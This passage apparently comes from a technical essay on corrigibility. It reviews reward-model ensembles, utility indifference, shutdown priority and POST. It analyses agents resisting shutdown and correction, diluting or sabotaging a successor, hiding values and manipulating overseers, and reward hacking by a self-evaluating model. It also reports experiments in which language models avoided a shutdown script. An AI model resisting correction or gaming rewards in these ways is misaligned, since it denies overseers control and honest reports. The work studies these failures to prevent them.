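The ensemble serves as the candidate set, so when all its reward models share an error, the true utility function is missing from that set. If every model rewards lists for their own sake, for example, none of them represents what people want. Responses with needless lists then get a high minimum score and low variance, so neither conservative rule discourages them. The maximin agent in the earlier section similarly chose a disastrous policy because all its known candidate utility functions scored it well.

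Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal such errors. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality q plus an error e. For any function h of the response, replacing q with q + h and every e with e − h leaves all the scores the same. So nobody can tell from the scores whether lists are good or every judge overrates them. Finding out requires outside information about quality or further assumptions.

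More judges don't solve this. Split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. With J judges, the variance of the mean's error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and the expected disagreement is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J. If both variances are 1, five judges give an error variance of 1.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. A hundred judges give 1.01 and 0.99. The shared part never averages out, and it never appears in the disagreement.

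*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a more varied ensemble failed because its members shared errors. A language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was how strongly an evaluator answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. Under much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to repeat its answer and insist that no other conclusion was logical. Averaging its own evaluation with those of three models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell.

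Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and 1 per cent worked nearly as well. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result, because the known answers are information from outside the ensemble. The experiment doesn't show whether the worst-case rule would have helped. Most of the evaluators endorsed the wrong solutions, but a single evaluator that didn't endorse them would be enough for the rule to work.

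Outside information can be wrong too. If researchers measure quality with only one stronger judge, its random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the other judges. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect by using two measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

### One formula behind the three rules

In 2023 the choice among the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty was largely a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who replaces the developers' beliefs about a response's reward with a more pessimistic distribution. The adversary pays a cost of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. For an ensemble with k equally weighted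 members, the reward after the adversary's best move is

−β · ln[(e^(−R1/β) + … + e^(−Rk/β)) / k]

This is the soft minimum from the previous section with t = 1/β, applied to one response at a time. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the developers' beliefs are normally distributed, the result equals the mean minus (variance)/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

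Response X has four scores of 2 and one of −3. The formula gives it 0.78 at β = 10, −1.42 at β = 1 and −2.60 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, the variance-penalty approximation gives −7, which is lower than any member's score, because the scores are far from normally distributed.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, although they estimate a typical error of about 71 per cent in a variance calculated from five members. For simplicity, they also set β equal to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, and they acknowledge that the two needn't be equal. The analysis includes no experiments and assumes that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they might be. If every member gives a response a score of 3, the formula returns 3 for any β, so no choice of β protects against a shared error.

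Newer methods often rely on the same assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when an ensemble's value estimates or simulated annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents, but explicitly assumes that scoring errors stay within a bound that rises with disagreement. An error on which all the estimates and annotators agree would violate that assumption. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons and derives the rewards from that model.

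*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) responds to uncertainty with optimism instead. The method draws several responses and a random reward function, and counts only the response that scores best under that function. If there are m equally likely reward functions, each rewarding a different response and giving the rest zero, the best policy produces each rewarded response with probability 1/m. The worst-case rule cannot rank the responses here, because every response scores zero under some function.

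This variety is useful if a person will choose among the responses, but it also means that a mistaken reward function keeps its influence. With two such reward functions and two responses per draw, the best policy gives each function's preferred response a probability equal to that function's credence. A mistaken function with a credence of 0.3 therefore determines 30 per cent of the responses.

### Penalising very low scores

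Some developers combine reward models that measure different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These resemble jimrandomh's value fragments more than rival accounts of everything people value. A plain sum lets a very helpful response make up for being dangerous. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform scores before adding them, so that very low scores count for more and further gains in high scores count for less. In their best version, a harmlessness score r becomes

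- ln(r + 1) if r is above 0
- 2r if r is 0 or below

Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 and 0. Each response totals 1. After the transformation, the first totals 4 − 6 = −2 and the second still totals 1.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters on each version of the reward and had a larger model compare the results. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75 per cent of comparisons for harmlessness and 52 per cent for helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61 per cent. When the researchers stopped doubling the low scores, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering. It isn't obvious why a milder penalty would have this effect, so the best settings may not carry over to other models.

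In the running case, the transformation can also be applied to each candidate's gain over shutdown and the results added. If each policy has one certain outcome, allowing the correction scores 2 × ln 3 = 2.20, dilution scores 1.50 and blocking scores −2.21. The agent allows the correction, and randomising offers no improvement. But if dilution lowers v1 and v2 by only 0.2 compared with allowing the correction, it scores 2.75 and the agent chooses it. A faulty scorer can also reject options more easily, because the transformation doubles its mistaken low scores.

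### Regret across training environments

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a different goal that happened to earn high reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

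Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in a thousand and rewards lie between 0 and 1, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese.

Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true reward on any mix of the same mazes. Maximin over mazes lacks this guarantee because its adversary can choose mazes with unreachable cheese, where the reward is always low but regret is zero, and the mouse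 has nothing to learn.

They tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The best method, which could edit mazes and knew the exact regret, was robust in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. When the same method had to estimate regret from the mouse's best past results, it did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. The estimates were misleading because the mouse rarely achieved the best possible result by chance.

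Here the researchers measure regret across environments, using one reward function that they assume is reliable. In the running case, regret is measured across candidate utility functions, and nobody has told the agent which is correct. An adversary could find situations where the candidates rank different actions highest, but people would still have to decide which candidate was right in each one.

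## Giving correction its own place in the rule

Under the rules so far, people can remove v3 only if the candidates' scores happen to favour its removal. Designers could instead write a requirement to accept correction into the rule itself. The calculations below use a credence of 0.5 in v3 unless otherwise stated. At that credence, an agent using the probability-weighted sum blocks the correction, because blocking scores 5 and allowing it scores 4.

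### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which compensates an agent for a change in its utility function, as in the two-adviser example. Soares and colleagues developed it for a shutdown button, so that the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, illustrates the problem with an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and builds ten cars in each. A petrol car adds 2 to the agent's utility until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and subtracts 2 after that. An electric car always adds 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can build one petrol car fewer and use the spare capacity to lobby them to press it later. A step of lobbying lowers utility by 2, while each step of delay raises it by 10. In Holtman's simulations, an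 agent that could delay the press by five steps at a time lobbied once every five steps and built petrol cars to the end.

Raising the reward for an electric car after the press to exactly 2 stops the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to find the right number before starting the agent, because if people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby over that choice too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution, which is to have the agent calculate the compensation itself at the moment of the press. Ignoring discounting, a press after step 6 leaves 19 steps, worth 380 with petrol cars and 190 with electric ones, so the compensation is the difference, 190. The total is then 500 whenever the press comes, minus 2 for each step of lobbying.

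In the running case, suppose the corrected agent cares only about v1 and v2, so that honest help with the successor scores 8. Without the correction, the best it can do is 5. The compensation is therefore −3, and allowing the correction ties with blocking it. If blocking takes any effort, the agent allows the correction, and afterwards it prefers honest help to dilution by 8 to 6.5. The compensation also removes any reason to welcome a correction. An agent with equal credences, which would have allowed the correction by 5.33 to 5 without compensation, is now indifferent.

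The agent's actions before the correction are harder to control. Suppose it can hide some of v3 in code that the successor will reuse, which lowers the best score after the correction from 8 to 6.5. The compensation then becomes −1.5 and the total is still 5, so the agent would hide v3 if doing so raised its score even slightly in the case where no correction comes. A fixed compensation of −3 would discourage this, because the total would fall to 3.5. But a fixed amount, like the reward for electric cars, would have to be exactly right.

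*Human Control* (2023) lists similar failures. An indifferent agent may neglect equipment that it uses only for shutting down, fail to make sure that it receives the right instruction, or build subagents that resist shutdown. Carey also found that an agent may still take a route around the button if the compensation matches only what the agent expects once it reaches the button.

*Causal indifference*, a later version, deals with some of these failures. The agent assumes that it cannot influence the instruction but prepares for every instruction it might get. If it assumes a 10 per cent chance of correction, hiding v3 lowers its expected utility by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, so it hides v3 only if doing so gains more than that when no correction comes. But the agent sees no harm in an act that happens to disconnect the button, since it assumes that its actions don't affect whether people can give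 the instruction.

Holtman builds compensation into a safety layer that designers can add to any utility maximiser, and proves that the layer meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, including the one about successors. The proofs cover worlds without forces strong enough to break the layer, and the simulated agent predicts its world perfectly. Holtman also mentions later work on an agent that meets every requirement but is still less corrigible than people would like.

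The layer makes the goals beneath it correctable, but the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer itself. If the designers connected it to the wrong button, the agent might protect that mistake as well. A defender could answer that people can rewrite everything once the agent is off. The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives three reasons why this may not be enough:

- The agent may hide its utility function before it shuts down.
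- People may want its own reports while they adjust it, as brain surgeons keep patients awake.
- Switching off a system that runs a hospital or a power grid could do great harm.

### Strict priority for shutdown orders

*Strict* or *lexicographic* priority works like alphabetical order. The agent compares its options on the first value and considers the second only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues argue that obedience to shutdown orders should be the first value.

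In their model, an act consists of whether the robot shuts down and what it does about its task. They require that the robot never block a shutdown the human has ordered and never shut down when the human wants it on. They also require that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other, which makes utility the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They prove that the first two requirements can then hold for every task only if the shutdown part changes with the human's order, for example by adding a bonus for doing whatever the human said.

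The bonus for obeying must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough, unless disobeying lets the robot finish two such tasks. With an infinite bonus, the robot could not choose between two ways of obeying, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5. Strict priority for obedience avoids both problems. Benavoli and colleagues would build in the top layer and let the robot learn only the task part. If the training data did not record which order the human had given, the robot would learn to favour shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common.

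In the running case, the result depends on what the top layer demands. The weighted sum then chooses among the policies that remain.

| Top layer | Policies left | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when told, and people give the order | S | S |
| Do not prevent the successor | A, C, S | A if the credence in v3 is below 0.6, otherwise C |
| Let nothing go on serving v3 | A, S | A |

The first version is the clearest, but people lose the 2 units of help that A would have given them. The second, like a veto, has the weakness of allowing dilution. If dilution lowers v1 and v2 by only 0.2, the agent dilutes at any credence above one sixth. The third secures an honest correction whatever the credences and units are. It also rules out the lotteries that allowed some blocking again under maximin and bargaining, because a policy that blocks a quarter of the time obeys only three quarters of the time.

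The same strictness can make an agent useless. If helping honestly carries a one-in-a-million risk of accidentally passing a trace of v3 to the successor, and shutting down carries none, the agent shuts down. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that won't drive to fetch coffee, because driving might kill someone and "do not kill" ranks above the errand. They answer that an order to shut down is much less ambiguous, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. This is a good defence of the first version in the table, but it doesn't extend to the third, where the agent must judge what counts as serving v3.

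Timing is a more serious difficulty. In the model, the human gives the order before the robot acts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a worse result now in order to control its button later. Before any order arrives, the options in the running case can tie on the top layer. The weighted sum then determines the choice, and the agent may cut the line that would have carried the order.

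### Adding layers below obedience

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, covers more of these cases. The agent's utility has five terms, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi weights the terms very unequally to get the effect of strict priority.

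Weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet the conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and any breach of the fourth term lowers that term by at least 0.5 before weighting. An agent that disables the switch and acts instead of waiting lowers the first term from 1 to −1 and so loses 20. The most it could gain is 12 on truthfulness, 5 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task, for a total of 19. But if disobedience also let it gain 2 on a second task, the total would be 21 and the agent would disobey. The designers must therefore limit the total the agent could gain. Benavoli and colleagues found the same problem with a finite bonus.

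Nayebi also proves a bound for an agent that has learned its utility imperfectly. With these weights, the probability of a failure is at most 3.2 times the sum of the planner's shortfall and four times the largest error in the learned utility. For the bound to guarantee a risk below 1 per cent, even a perfect planner would need a learned utility within about 0.0008 of the true one in every possible history, on a scale 46 units wide. The bound is real progress over having none, but such accuracy would be hard to confirm in situations the agent has never met.

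A further theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create subagents. Nayebi shows that obedience alone doesn't make an agent beneficial. People can expect no net harm if they switch the agent off whenever, given what they know, continuing looks worse than stopping, and if stopping at once is harmless on average. No general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever become incorrigible, although people can check whether it does so within a limited number of steps.

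In the running case, this agent would wait for people's decision about v3 even before they gave an order, which excludes B and E. It is less clear whether the agent would avoid dilution. The truthfulness term penalises only false statements, so an agent that put some of v3 into the successor without saying so would still get the full score on that term, and people might approve its work without noticing.

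Nayebi's fourth term also penalizes the agent for changing its own values and weights or getting people to change them. The penalty is measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for a change that people make on their own initiative. But if the agent honestly reported a flaw in its weights, people would be more likely to change them. The agent would therefore score better on this term by keeping quiet, which isn't lying. People could still switch it off and rewrite the weights, but they would have to discover the flaw themselves.

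### Duties and instructions

*Absolutist AI* (2023) offers a related design in which the agent prefers that nobody press the button but has duties not to interfere and to comply. The designers then don't need to balance any utilities. But the agent still has a reason to look for loopholes, so the designers must state the duties precisely and train the agent properly to follow them.

Telling a system that shutdown comes first does not give its decision rule a top layer for shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen language models solve maths problems and warned them partway through that the next step would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate of avoidance fell to 2 per cent for o3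 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of runs when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Benavoli and colleagues add that most of the models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which developers generally intend to outrank what the user writes. However, other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how or why to shut down, so some of it may have come from confusion about the instructions. Models also treat a stated priority as more text to interpret, so the experiment doesn't test an agent with a built-in order of values.

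A built-in priority can be wrong too. An agent that puts shutdown orders above everything else will obey a thief who has learned how to send them. If "do not kill" is also near the top, the designers must decide in advance whether that rule or the shutdown order comes first when stopping would kill someone. Whoever controls the shutdown switch can also reorder the agent's priorities, so the security of the design depends on who has that control.

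### Averaging present and future utility functions

In a 2019 book on choices that change what a person wants, Pettigrew argues that people should give weight to the values they will have as well as those they have now. Goldstein's draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies this idea to an AI agent, which scores each action by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it will have after the action.

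Goldstein's example is an AI that has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. It can make 500 more, or it can let people change its goal to making staples, worth 10 each, and then make 500 staples.

| | Present function | Future function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary maximiser considers only the first column and refuses. The averaging agent accepts, but only because a staple is worth so much. If staples were worth 1 each, accepting would average 500 and the agent would refuse. They must be worth more than 3 each for it to accept. Goldstein calls this the *sweetening* condition, and adds that the AI must trust people to provide the new function they promise.

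In the running case, suppose the agent's future function counts only v1 and v2 if it allows the correction, and is otherwise unchanged. With a credence of 0.5 in v3, allowing scores 4 by the present function and 8 by the future one, which averages 6. Blocking scores 5 by both. The agent allows the correction as long as its credence in v3 is below two thirds, whereas under the ordinary weighted sum the limit is 0.375. Above two thirds, it serves v3 alone. Easy dilution is still a problem, because it beats honest help once the credence exceeds one third.

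The agent also has a reason to adopt whatever goal is easiest to satisfy. Instead of making paperclips, Goldstein's AI might work out how to value each one at 10, or manipulate people into making that change. At the extreme, a function that scored every outcome at 100,000 would guarantee an average of at least 50,000, even if the AI made nothing.

One remedy is to give a future function less weight the higher the utilities it assigns. If the future function assigns 10 to each staple, the present function needs a weight of about 0.89 for the AI to be indifferent between paperclips and staples. If it assigns 100 to each staple, that weight must be about 0.99. The remedy therefore requires the same exact balancing as utility indifference. It also fails if the future function assigns less than 1,000 in total to 500 staples, because no choice of weights will then make the AI accept that function.

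Goldstein's other remedy is for the AI to count its future utility functions only when an action takes little effort, measured for instance in computation. People can then make it easy for the AI to accept a change they want and hard for it to obtain one they don't. An elaborate scheme to manipulate them would take a lot of effort, so the AI would judge it by its present goal and see no gain. Goldstein recognises that the AI might still manipulate people in small steps that each take little effort, and suggests combining the two remedies so that each step gains too little to be worthwhile. Effort seems a weak safeguard for very capable systems, though, because more capable systems need less computation to persuade someone.

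The approach has two advantages. It covers any change of goal, not only shutdown, and it doesn't require the agent to be uncertain, so the agent has no special incentive to study people until it no longer needs them. But the agent doesn't consider whether the new function is correct, so it would accept a worse goal from a stranger if the stranger's function were sweeter and the promise credible. Designers who wanted to be the only ones able to change the goal would need a further rule about whose offers count.

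### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley starts from a 2024 theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

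An agent is safe only if it has no preference either way, and an ordinary utility function rarely produces such an agent. Even if a short life and a long life have exactly the same utility, any improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore drops completeness, the requirement that Wang questioned. His agents have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's history up to shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step history and a twenty-step one, however much better either becomes.

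In his 2025 work, Thornley adds conditions under which such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Suppose that chance is 0.5 and the agent has two plans:

| Plan | Score if shut down early | Score if not | True chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Work less and obstruct the button | 3 | 9 | 0.1 |

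An ordinary maximiser expects 7 from the first plan and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 from the second, so it obstructs the button. Thornley's agent uses 0.5 for both plans and gets 7 and 6, so it works normally. This holds even if its only goal is to make paperclips. The main attraction of the proposal is that designers don't have to get the agent's goals right to make it accept shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents in this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the training method rewards agents for varying how long they last. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the game lengths, which is 1 if an agent picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects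 with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that this imposes a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in return for safety. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both get the maximum score for usefulness. The article compares this with someone who reasons that they will be richer for not paying their taxes whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

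How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If people keep it running, it can use the time as well as any other agent. The loss arises when the agent has to do something to stay on, such as recharging its battery, if running flat counts as shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether this loss is worth accepting, on the grounds that agents that care about human preferences will probably accept shutdown anyway. But POST is meant for agents that turn out not to care about those preferences.

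Hudson points out that when the agent compares histories of a given length, it assumes it will last that long, even if people have just ordered it to shut down and it has only a tiny chance of surviving the order. It may therefore keep preparing for a future it will almost certainly not have. Hudson's own transformation, which designers can apply to any goal, meets four of the five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and an extension addresses the one about successors.

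POST secures less in the running case than it first seems to. S ends the agent's life at once, A and C end it when the successor takes over, and B and E let it continue. The agent has no preference between the three lengths. If it picked one at random, then a third of the time it would keep the successor from taking over. In Thornley's 2025 version, it would instead treat its chance of being replaced as fixed and give up nothing to change that chance.

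A and C have the same length, however, so the agent compares them by its ordinary preferences. If it uses the weighted sum, it dilutes the correction once its credence in v3 exceeds 0.6, or one sixth if dilution has little downside. The agent could also sabotage the successor without running longer, for example by corrupting the successor's code and then stopping on schedule, and POST gives it no reason not to.

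The same gap affects later changes to the agent. If people discover a fault in its goals, they can shut it down and rewrite the goals. But if they try to retrain it while it is running, it may run for just as long with the new goals as with the old, and it then has the ordinary incentive to resist. Designers would therefore have to shut the agent down before every correction and train it to count a pause for retraining as the end of a trajectory.
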